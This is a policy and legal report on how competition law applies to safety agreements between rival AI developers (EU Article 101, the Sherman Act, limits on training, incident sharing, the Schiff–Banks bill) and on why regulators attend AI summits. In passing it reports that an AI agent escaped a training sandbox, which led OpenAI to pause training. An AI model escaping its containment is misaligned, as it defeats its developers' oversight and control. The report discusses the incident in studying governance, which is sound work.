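The opposing argument is that more rivals make a race more dangerous. A developer that wants to spend three more months testing a model loses some revenue if it has no close competitor. If several competitors are about to release similar models, it may lose its customers and investors for good, so it has a strong reason to shorten the tests. Its competitors have the same reason, so all of them may test less than any of them would like. More developers also mean more work for the authorities. The EU AI Office's small safety staff could examine three companies far more thoroughly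 than thirty.

Some developers seem to accept at least part of this reasoning. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so they can slow development together. The US administration replied that the developers wanted to protect themselves from competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that seek safety regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But an agreement to slow down might both reduce the danger and keep newcomers from catching up.

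Competition protects people better against harms to a developer's own customers than against catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of safety institutes. If an agent leaks its user's data, the user can switch to a safer product, so competition gives developers a reason to improve. But if someone uses a model to attack a power grid, most of the victims are not the developer's customers and cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

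The number of companies is also a poor guide to how hard they compete. Three developers hold most of the market for agents, yet Ferguson described competition between the makers of language models as "pretty ferocious" in August 2026. So a market can have the disadvantages of both concentration and a race. Breaking up control over chips or cloud computing would make it cheaper for other companies to enter the market. That would reduce dependence on the leaders but might increase the pressure on them to release models early. A competition authority that took safety seriously would have to consider both effects, and the 2024 texts contain little guidance on the second.

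### Do the American authorities still stand by the 2024 texts?

Neither American signatory of the July statement is still in office. Ferguson replaced Khan at the FTC. Slater later took Kanter's post at the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and by April 2026 Omeed Assefi was its acting head. Because the 2024 texts are not binding, new leadership could abandon them without formally withdrawing. The new officials' statements about the same risks are therefore the best available evidence of whether the agencies still support those texts.

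They largely agree with their predecessors on key inputs. Ferguson sees the greatest risks to competition in the chips, power and construction needed to build AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Unlike the 2024 list, his includes construction and power, but the worry about scarce resources is the same. He appears less concerned about the models themselves.

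Slater also continued to warn about concentration, and thought AI might allow more control over speech than today's digital platforms do. Mintz's *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater's Keynote Address* (2025) summarises a speech in which she rejected the idea that the United States should back monopolies to beat China. She credited strong enforcement with helping to produce earlier breakthroughs, including semiconductors and smartphones. This supports the July statement's approach to market power, although her reasons had more to do with free speech and national strength.

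The Justice Department is still worried about cooperation between companies as well. In April 2026, Assefi said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies to break the law by sharing information and collaborating (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). The Rome communiqué had also warned about improper information sharing.

The Americans also still take part in international meetings. In September 2025, Ferguson addressed the Seoul International Competition Forum and congratulated Benoît Cœuré, the president of the French authority, on becoming chair of the OECD's Competition Committee (Ferguson, 2025, *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson then explained how he understood his own mandate.

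The American authorities thus still share most of the concerns in the 2024 texts, but that does not mean they endorse the three principles. An American signature on a new G7 communiqué about key inputs would be much better evidence of endorsement. The main risks and principles of 2024 did not address cooperation between companies for the sake of safety, and the American position on it was still open in September 2026. A senior US official said that month that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

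## Legal analysis of safety agreements between rival AI companies

Governments at AI summits obtain safety commitments from competing companies, such as those that leading AI developers made in Seoul in 2024. Competition law restricts agreements between competitors, even well-intentioned ones. A competition authority that did not attend a summit could therefore challenge a commitment that governments there welcomed.

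Government encouragement is a poor defence against a competition claim. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high, and later argued that federal officials had known about it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval did not give the companies immunity. Similarly, under EU law, companies escape liability if legislation leaves them no choice, but not if a government merely encouraged them.

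A company can slow down on its own without breaking competition rules. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. The legal risk starts when companies make their restraint depend on their rivals' restraint. If four developers each make the same promise to a government and would keep it whatever the others did, there may be no agreement between them, but if each promises only because the others do, a court could well find one. Mutual promises are also more useful for safety, because they ease the pressure to race.

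### The EU test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union works in two stages. The first, Article 101(1), prohibits agreements and looser coordination between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. The treaty's examples include agreements that limit "technical development". Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are so clearly harmful that an authority doesn't have to prove their effects. For the rest, it must show actual or likely harm to prices, output, quality or innovation.

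Article 101(3) then exempts a restrictive agreement if the companies can prove four things:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Each restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

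Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. If they judge wrongly, the agreement is void and the European Commission can fine each of them up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The same rules apply to American developers if their agreement affects the EU market.

Two older cases suggest how the European Commission might see an agreement on AI. In 1999, it exempted an agreement between washing machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient machines, because consumers would save on electricity and everyone would benefit from less pollution. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to limit AI capabilities would resemble both cases, since it would hold back technical improvements, as the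 car makers did, but might also make the products better in another way, by making them safer.

### The US test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover most ordinary contracts, so American courts ban only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal in every case ("per se"). They judge most others under the rule of reason, which has three main steps:

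1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market.
2. The companies show that it also has a benefit for competition, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff shows that the companies could have achieved this benefit with less harm to competition.

If the plaintiff fails at the third step, the court may still weigh the harm against the benefit. The federal government, US states, and customers can all sue, and customers can claim three times their losses.

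Safety on its own does not count as a benefit at the second step. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. Without examining whether this was true, the Supreme Court held that the rule of reason is about a restraint's effect on competition, and that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. Companies that consider competition too dangerous in their industry would need Congress to make an exception.

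The ruling still leaves room for some safety agreements. If customers can't tell safe products from unsafe ones, a shared safety label may help them choose, which improves competition. But an agreement that protects people mainly by reducing competition is much harder to defend.

### An agreement not to train above a limit

Suppose the four leading developers, which together serve most of the market, agree not to train any model above a certain capability level until they have shown that their safeguards work.

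In the EU, Article 101(1) would very likely apply, because the developers compete and the agreement limits technical development. The Commission might treat it like the diesel agreement and not require proof of its effects. The developers would reply that the agreement was meant to prevent accidents. EU courts have sometimes accepted that rules serving a legitimate public aim, such as a bar association's rules for lawyers, fall outside Article 101(1). But in December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that this exception does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

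The developers would then have to meet the four conditions of Article 101(3).

- Progress: fewer accidents could count, but the developers would need evidence that models above the limit are dangerous and that the safeguards help.
- Fair share for consumers: users would have to wait longer for better models, while many of the people protected from a catastrophe might not be customers at all. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, in their chapter on sustainability, accept benefits to society if the people who benefit largely overlap with the consumers in the market. So many Europeans use AI that the developers could argue this.
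- Indispensability: the Commission would ask whether the developers could train the models and simply not release them. A ban on training makes sense only if training itself is dangerous, as OpenAI's escaped agent suggests it can be.
- Remaining competition: the developers could still compete on price, speed and reliability, and newcomers would not be bound by the limit.

The requirement that some competition remain is awkward for a safety agreement. If only four developers agree not to train a dangerous model, a fifth can train it and overtake them. If every developer joins, the agreement protects people better but leaves less competition.

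A US court would first have to decide whether an agreement to hold back better AI models was illegal per se. Such an agreement resembles a promise to restrict output, which courts usually condemn without further inquiry. But courts are more hesitant to do this with unfamiliar kinds of agreements, so they might apply the rule of reason instead. The plaintiff could then show harm fairly easily, because the agreement would delay customers' access to better models.

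The developers would struggle at the second step. If they argued that a race between them is dangerous, they would be repeating the engineers' argument of 1978. They would do better to argue that hospitals and banks won't buy AI they can't trust, so proven safeguards would enlarge the market. But this argument supports safeguards on the models they sell and hardly explains a limit on training. At the third step, the plaintiff could point to a common test as a less restrictive alternative.

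The agreement therefore has a better chance under EU law, which lets companies count benefits other than increased competition if they can prove them. Under US law, it would be risky even if everyone believed the developers' motives.

### Incident reports and common tests

Most cooperation on safety restricts competition far less than a limit on training does.

| | Limit on training | Sharing incident reports | Common testing standard |
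|---|---|---|---|
| What each developer gives up | The freedom to train a better model | Nothing, if it decides alone how to respond | Nothing, if using the test is voluntary |
| Main legal danger | Less innovation and choice | Reports that reveal prices, launch dates or unreleased products | A test designed to keep out a competitor |
| Article 101 | Very likely a restriction, so the developers need an exemption | Usually lawful if the reports are purely technical | Usually lawful if the process is open, transparent and voluntary and everyone has fair access to the standard |
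| Sherman Act | Serious risk, possibly illegal per se | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Rule of reason, usually lawful |

In an incident report, a developer can tell its competitors that an agent escaped through a certain software fault and explain how to fix it. But if it adds that it will now postpone its next model by three months, the competitors learn something commercially valuable and may slow down too. An independent body could remove the commercial details before passing the report on.

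Companies can also misuse testing standards to exclude competing products. In the 1980s, American makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a meeting of the association that writes the country's model electrical code to vote against plastic tubing. Although they had safety arguments against plastic, the Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that they were not immune from competition law.

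A standard also becomes closer to a limit if developers agree not to release models that fail the test. Developers could avoid much of this problem by using methods that governments have written, such as the Network's best practice document, which each developer can adopt without making an agreement with its competitors.

### The 2026 proposal for agreed limits

The limit on training is close to a real proposal. On 23 November 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted the industry to adopt limits based on a shared measure, perplexity. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's position that developers should agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human capabilities. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities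 grow, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Altman and Brockman called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

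Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. A competition authority would need all three answers. It could not judge whether a limit was indispensable without knowing the level. It would also worry if competitors policed one another, as cartel members do to catch cheating, so an independent inspector would be safer.

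Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

If perplexity is a poor guide to capability, as he argues, a limit based on it could stop a harmless model and let a dangerous one through. The developers would then find it hard to show that the restriction was indispensable under EU law, and an American plaintiff could argue that a better measure would do less harm to competition.

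Publishing the figures is less suspicious than exchanging them in private, because customers and newcomers can see them too. Figures for unreleased models would be more sensitive, since competitors would learn from them how far ahead or behind they were.

A public proposal and a critical reply do not amount to an agreement, but developers have reason to be careful about what they do next because a private plaintiff has already sued. In September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. OpenAI made its proposal two months later, so the plaintiff must have relied on earlier conduct.

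### What scholars and lawyers disagree about

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield started much of this discussion with *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (2021), in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*. Their analysis, mainly under EU law, covered forms of cooperation that AI researchers had proposed. One was a promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable AI before OpenAI did. Hua and Belfield found that the legal risk varied a lot between proposals and that companies could reduce it through careful design. They wanted to address the tensions between competition law and cooperation before companies broke the law or gave up useful cooperation for fear of breaking it.

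In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one model fails, its developer pauses, and so do others working on similar models. They consider four versions: pauses under public pressure alone, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor whose findings trigger the pause, and a legal requirement. The agreement between developers raises the clearest competition law problem. A legal requirement largely avoids this problem but needs a government willing to act.

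By autumn 2026, OpenAI had approached members of Congress to find out whether a coordinated slowdown would break competition law, according to *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026). Lawyers disagreed about how serious the obstacle was. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argued that developers have more room to work together on safety than the debate about a waiver suggests, because several existing routes give them different degrees of protection and oversight. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

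The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of unnamed competition law experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred regulation in advance, saying that developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives.

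If a competition authority approves a slowdown because it makes AI safer, it is weighing a loss of competition against a benefit of a different kind. A third expert thought the 1978 *Professional Engineers* ruling arguably forbids this, and doubted that competition authorities know enough to do it. Allowing it for safety could also lead other industries to ask for the same treatment for their own social goals. The expert still wanted authorities to issue guidance, because they can change it more easily than Congress can change a law.

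A safety institute could supply some of the missing expertise by telling a competition authority whether a risk is real and whether a proposed limit would reduce it. The authority would then judge the effect on the market.

### Guidance from the authorities

An authority can tell companies in advance how it views a plan. In the US, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge their plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. The agencies can respond quickly, and in March 2020 they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. But customers can still sue after a favourable letter, so it would not have protected developers from a lawsuit like the one in September.

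The European Commission can also issue guidance letters on new legal questions. In July 2025, it issued one on a plan by port terminal operators to buy electric equipment together. The 2023 guidance on environmental agreements from Britain's CMA might be an even better model for AI. It lets companies that agree to fight climate change together count the benefits to all UK consumers, including people who don't buy their products. Guidance on AI could let companies count the benefits of reducing catastrophic risks in the same way, since most of the people protected may not be customers.

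No competition authority appears to have issued guidance specifically on agreements to slow or limit AI development. American companies also lost more general guidance on 11 December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies said the guidelines did not take account of technologies such as AI and might lead companies to expect protection that the law does not give, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). The FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 for the withdrawal.

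The agencies' new leaders objected to the withdrawal. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, with comments due by 24 April. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark". In the announcement, the agencies asked about algorithmic pricing, data sharing and cooperation over labour, among other subjects, but did not mention AI safety.

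The agencies were still updating the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They do not appear to have published a replacement since. Even new guidelines might not help much with an agreement to limit training if they covered only ordinary business partnerships.

### A statutory exemption

Congress could change the law itself. In July 2026, senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would exempt two kinds of cooperation from competition law:

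- Companies could share information or help one another with defined AI security risks. These include theft by hostile states, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers.
- They could agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI in order to reduce these risks. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

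The four developers in the example could therefore go ahead after giving notice, without waiting for approval. If someone sued them, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that other purposes played at most an insubstantial part. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. The court would then have to decide whether slowing AI down made it more dangerous, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

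The bill explicitly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts from its exemption for sharing information, but it has no equivalent sentence for agreements to delay or limit AI. Companies that used a delay to raise prices would probably still fail the purpose test, but a similar sentence would make this clearer.

Much of the support for the bill may have little to do with slowing AI down. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Gail Slater, formerly of the Justice Department, all support the bill, but their statements concern sharing information and coordinating defences, and none of them endorses an agreement to slow AI down.

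Representative Bob Latta drafted a similar exemption in June as an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The amendment also places the burden of proof on the companies. Senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Experts were still debating in mid-November whether Congress should create an exemption, which suggests that none had become law by then.

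### Limits that a government orders or supervises

A government can avoid most of the problem by imposing a limit itself. If a law requires every developer to stop at the same point, the developers do not need an agreement with one another. The EU AI Office already has such powers over individual developers. According to Constantin, Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI.

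A middle option is for companies to write an agreement under government supervision. Under a procedure in the US Defense Production Act, officials attend the meetings, the Attorney General reviews the agreement's effect on competition, and companies that follow the agreement gain a defence against competition claims. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. For AI, officials could keep commercial matters out of the discussions and end the agreement when it was no longer needed.

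Supervision by one government would not protect companies from competition law elsewhere. If Congress passed the Schiff–Banks bill, American developers could agree on a limit, but the European Commission could still fine them under Article 101. The US Justice Department might not be able to warn the Commission, because the bill would let it use the companies' notices only to seek an injunction. The developers would have to approach the Commission themselves, ideally before announcing the agreement at a summit.

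## Mandates and stated reasons as evidence of why participation differs

A competition authority can punish an agreement that ministers welcomed at a summit, and data protection authorities supervise much of the data behind the models discussed at summits. Both have a stake in these meetings, yet some attend and many do not. Regulators' mandates and publicly stated reasons help to explain the difference. A mandate is the legal text that determines what a regulator may work on and whose instructions it may take, so it shows only what the regulator is allowed to do. Regulators and governments have occasionally given reasons in parliamentary hearings, speeches and announcements, though these can be incomplete or merely polite.

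### Seven possible explanations

- Hosts invite governments. An independent authority gets a seat only if the host makes an exception or its own government gives it a place.
- There are few places. With about 100 seats, a host chooses ministers and company executives before regulators.
- The agenda is about future catastrophes. Regulators deal mostly with harms that have already happened or soon will, so neither they nor the host see much reason for them to come.
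- The law limits their work. A regulator that spends public money on a subject outside its statute can expect criticism from parliament or a challenge in court.
- They need to keep their distance. An authority that may have to fine a company, or investigate its own government, could look biased if it sat with executives or signed a political text.
- They are short of staff or money. A small authority with a backlog of complaints cannot easily spare an expert for a week abroad.
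- National politics changes. A new government appoints a new head or loses interest in a subject, and the authority's international work changes with it.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same regulator, but they lead to different expectations. If a shortage of seats were the only obstacle, for example, regulators would attend as soon as the summits grew, whatever the agenda.

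### What British regulators told Parliament

On 25 October 2023, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked four regulators and their joint forum, the DRCF, about the Bletchley Park summit, which was a week away. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records their answers.

| Body | Witness | Position on the summit | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Melanie Dawes, chief executive | Invited but unable to go | None |
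| CMA | Will Hayter, senior director | Not part of the main summit | The summit was about frontier safety, and the CMA deals with competition and consumers |
| ICO | John Edwards, commissioner | Not represented | None |
| Financial Conduct Authority | Jessica Rusu, chief data officer | No invitation | None |
| DRCF | Kate Jones, chief executive | Not attending | Frontier risks fell "slightly outside" much of its work |

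Both witnesses who gave a reason said, in essence, that the summit's subject did not match their own, and neither complained about this. Jones thought frontier risk, meaning risk from the most advanced models, was the right topic. Edwards, who gave no reason for the ICO's absence, saw value in a forum that could prepare for the next generation of AI.

Ofcom's Dawes, by contrast, called missing the event "extremely disappointing". She described her invitation as being for "the day that the Department is organising around its particular remit", which could mean part of the summit or a separate meeting, though Jones took it to mean the summit. Ofcom had also lent the government's summit team a member of staff to advise on technology and industry. A list of participants would not show the invitation or the staff loan.

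The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which organised the summit, is the sponsoring ministry of both Ofcom and the ICO, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. If the department had simply invited the regulators closest to it, it would probably have invited Edwards too. He said only that the ICO was not represented.

#### The government's reasons

In its introduction to the summit, the UK government said the event would concentrate on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. It considered misinformation, bias and the automation of jobs better left to existing international and domestic processes. It also wanted to keep the discussion small.

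Britain's domestic process relied mainly on existing regulators, so the government's choice of scope implied that the summit would cover frontier risks and the regulators would cover most other AI risks. This is an inference, because no official statement appears to explain why the regulators as a group had no seats. When an MP asked for the invitation and attendance lists in November 2023, the government replied that governments, international organisations, companies, academics and civil society had attended, and did not mention regulators. In January 2024 it promised a more detailed list of attendees and said it was following data protection procedures in the meantime.

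The agenda was also a choice. Ritchie and colleagues recount that a House of Lords committee proposed in 2018 that Britain host a summit on the ethical deployment of AI, a subject on which the regulators would have had much to contribute. The summit held five years later had a different main subject. In July 2022, the government had also asked regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones. A regulator that followed this request had little reason to ask to attend a meeting about dangers that had mostly not yet occurred.

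According to the UK government's summary, people from outside government who took part in the pre-summit events mentioned deepfakes, online harms, financial crime and monopoly power, which are all subjects that regulators handle.

#### Do the other explanations fit?

The CMA's reason is credible because it is consistent with the authority's earlier work. Its 2023 review of foundation models left out online safety, data protection and security, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. At the hearing, the committee's chair asked Hayter who decides whether Britain should favour open-source AI if it helps competition but may be less safe. Hayter said that was for the government to decide.

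British statutes limit what regulators work on but do not confine them to domestic work. The law that set up the CMA requires it to promote competition both within and outside the United Kingdom, and the Data Protection Act 2018 requires the Information Commissioner to develop cooperation with other countries. A lack of legal power to work internationally therefore cannot explain either regulator's absence.

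The CMA's reason also applies less well to the ICO. Some of the companies going to Bletchley Park trained models on personal data, so the ICO had legal questions for several attendees.

When asked about the summit, none of the five witnesses mentioned a need to keep their distance from companies or ministers. Regulators might not admit this in public, but Ofcom had lent the government a member of staff, and the regulators were happy to appear at events around the summit. The DRCF had planned one for 2 November, the summit's second day, with all four of its members represented. Hayter had spoken at another the day before the hearing.

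These events also make a shortage of time or travel money an unlikely explanation. Bletchley Park is about 50 miles from London, and Edwards mentioned that the Global Privacy Assembly had met in Bermuda the previous week. The Financial Conduct Authority was chairing a global network of more than 80 financial regulators. The DRCF had recently founded its own international network with the Netherlands, Ireland and Australia, and Canada was joining.

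Technical experts were scarcer. Ofcom had about 50 specialists in data science and machine learning among some 1,350 staff, and the DRCF's central unit had about 18 people. Hayter said the CMA could never match the technology industry's salaries. The shortage of experts could limit what a regulator could contribute to a discussion of frontier models, but it hardly explains why a regulator could not spare anyone for two days.

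Dawes gave a more basic reason for leaving such meetings to others, although she was not discussing the summit. She told MPs that much of the work on new AI risks would have to come from international standards and "agreement between Governments". A regulator that sees international agreements as ministers' business may not ask to attend.

### When one body does several jobs

The European Commission took part in the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, but no British regulator did. The difference may reflect how the EU and Britain divide public powers more than their attitudes to regulation.

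| Job | EU | UK | Singapore | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks at summits | Commission, alongside member states | Ministers | Ministers | Ministers |
| Tests advanced models | AI Office, part of the Commission | AI Security Institute | AI Safety Institute, with IMDA | AI Safety Institute |
| Enforces data protection law | National authorities | ICO | Commission within IMDA | Independent commission |
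| Enforces competition law | Commission and national authorities | CMA | Separate competition commission | Independent commission |
| Regulates communications | National regulators, with the Commission for the largest online platforms | Ofcom | IMDA | Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications |

The EU's treaties make the Commission responsible for representing the Union abroad, with foreign and security policy as the main exception. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke at Bletchley Park as a political leader, but the institution she heads also enforces competition law and now regulates general-purpose AI models, so it did not need a separate invitation as a regulator. In Britain, the invitation to ministers covered only the government, not regulators.

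This arrangement does not include the national authorities that enforce data protection law, which the GDPR requires to act with "complete independence" and take no instructions from anyone. The Commission cannot speak for them, so its presence at a summit does not show whether anyone consulted them.

Other countries may also have reasons to want a particular regulator to take part. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) points out that the AI Office was drafting codes of practice for the developers of the most advanced models, almost all of them American. It argues that taking part alongside the office gave the United States a valuable chance to shape norms that the EU might apply. A regulator that is still writing its rules is therefore an attractive partner, including for governments that dislike regulation.

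Singapore combines its powers differently. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates telecoms and media, includes the data protection commission, promotes the digital industry and helps to test AI. With the AI Verify Foundation, it launched a pilot for testing generative AI applications, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The same article reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, praised the Network of safety institutes for "taking joint action" and not just exchanging notes. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives* directs readers to IMDA for the material on a joint testing exercise and a study of how models' safeguards hold up in Asian languages and cultures. In Singapore, a regulator therefore takes part in safety work because testing is also one of its jobs.

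In Japan, a ministry regulates communications, and its parliamentary vice-minister attended the Seoul summit. Independent commissions oversee data protection and competition. Neither commission is on the official lists for Bletchley Park or Seoul, although both meet their counterparts through the G7. National wealth and politics were the same for all three bodies, so independence from government is a more likely explanation for the difference. However, the ministry was also involved in Japan's AI diplomacy and may have attended for that reason alone.

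### Why the French, Korean and Indian authorities took part

Host governments can change who attends. Data Privacy Brasil's *Briefing sobre a Cúpula de Impacto de IA de 2026* (2026), by a Brazilian research organisation, compares the summits to a "diplomatic fair" at which the host has wide freedom to organise the event while states negotiate over who will hold the next ones. Because the summits have no fixed rules on membership, France could put the head of its data protection authority on the main programme in Paris and India could accommodate the head of its competition authority in New Delhi, while the British hosts used the same freedom differently.

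The French authority, the CNIL, said in its announcement that it wanted to promote AI that respects fundamental rights while supporting an innovative European industry. It listed large-scale data collection, discriminatory bias and fully automated decisions as problems it already dealt with. It also hoped that its side event with South Korea's PIPC would promote data protection internationally. These are reasons to attend a summit that discusses present-day AI, and they would have been weaker reasons to attend the one at Bletchley Park.

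If the prime minister asks, French law also allows the CNIL to help prepare France's position in international negotiations on personal data and to join the French delegation to international bodies in that field. Its independence therefore does not rule out a place in a national delegation, but the government decides whether to offer one.

The PIPC's legal position is similarly mixed, since Korean law places it under the prime minister but requires it to work independently. It is not on the official list for the 2024 summit in Seoul, though its staff could have attended as part of the host's team. Nine months later it was organising a meeting in Paris. If cost had been the main obstacle, the PIPC would have found it easier to take part in Seoul than in Paris. It probably helped that the CNIL is based in Paris and already shared the PIPC's interest in data governance.

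On 19 December 2025, the Competition Commission of India (CCI) held a workshop on AI, competition and governance with Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association. The CCI lists it as an official pre-summit event. The CCI's chair, Ravneet Kaur, said there that the rapid spread of AI required closer coordination among regulators, according to Gupta (2025) in the *Financial Express*. She added that AI markets were changing at a pace that tested traditional enforcement. At the summit two months later, she said that regulators like hers had to be alert to the systems companies were putting in place, as Chitravanshi reported.

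India's Competition Act gives the CCI a duty to promote competition and raise awareness of it, which covers a speech or a workshop. However, the CCI needs the central government's approval for an arrangement with a foreign authority. This could help explain why Kaur spoke in New Delhi but announced no joint work with her foreign counterparts, although she did not give this as a reason.

The Indian case is also the best evidence that regulators do not have to avoid events with industry backing. The CCI had found large technology companies in breach of competition law, yet it organised an event with the industry's own association. Its chair then spoke at a summit where private companies sponsored a large part of the event, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit*. The case does not settle whether regulators avoid signing political texts, because governments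 sign the summit declarations and a regulator rarely has the chance to refuse.

The Paris and New Delhi summits were much larger than the one at Bletchley Park and covered broader subjects. The ITU counts almost 1,000 attendees on the first day in Paris and describes the summit's approach to security as pragmatic, focused more on tools than on rules. In New Delhi, CUTS saw a shift from the capabilities of frontier models towards deployment, governance and economic structure. An Indian competition authority could have contributed to discussions of all three.

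### African and Latin American authorities

Kenya is the only African founding member of the Network. It sent Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy for technology, to the launch in San Francisco, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* traces Kenya's prominence to a strategy that began when President William Ruto created the envoy's post in March 2024. Kenya has a data protection commissioner and a competition authority, but it joined the Network through the president's office.

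Governments also decided which countries would belong to the Network. According to CSIS, Italy and Germany had signed the Network's founding statement in Seoul and were potential members, but in September 2024 the US secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya would be the final member. Seah and colleagues report that Kenya then wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third joint test, covering topics including phishing and impersonation.

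The Nigeria Data Protection Commission has been active abroad, but mostly among people who work on privacy. *Nigeria Joins 95 Countries to Address AI’s Impact on Privacy* (Onyeagoro, 2025) reports that the commission's head, Vincent Olatunji, led its delegation to the Global Privacy Assembly in Seoul in September 2025. In 2026 he attended a conference of privacy professionals in Washington, where he took part in a session on AI governance in Africa, according to the commission's *Data as the Cornerstone* (2026).

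He also went to Abidjan that year for the annual meeting of the Network of African Data Protection Authorities. Its theme was how such authorities should regulate innovative technologies, according to the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *Shaping Africa's Digital Economy* (2026). Travel costs alone do not keep an authority away from AI summits if it can send its head to three continents in under two years. It may still prefer meetings in its own field where it is a full member.

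Brazil took part in the Paris summit through both its foreign minister and its data protection authority, the ANPD. On 10 February 2025 the foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, joined a panel and called for international governance of AI that includes developing countries, as O Mundo Diplomático reported. The same day, the ANPD and the CNIL announced closer cooperation. They had discussed regulatory sandboxes, AI governance and data flows between Brazil, the EU and the UK, according to Digital Policy Alert. They had also translated an educational manga about data protection into Portuguese.

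Data Privacy Brasil expected Brazil to send a large delegation to the New Delhi summit, including President Lula and representatives of the foreign, science and public management ministries. It did not mention the ANPD, but this was a forecast rather than a list of delegates, so ANPD staff may have gone too.

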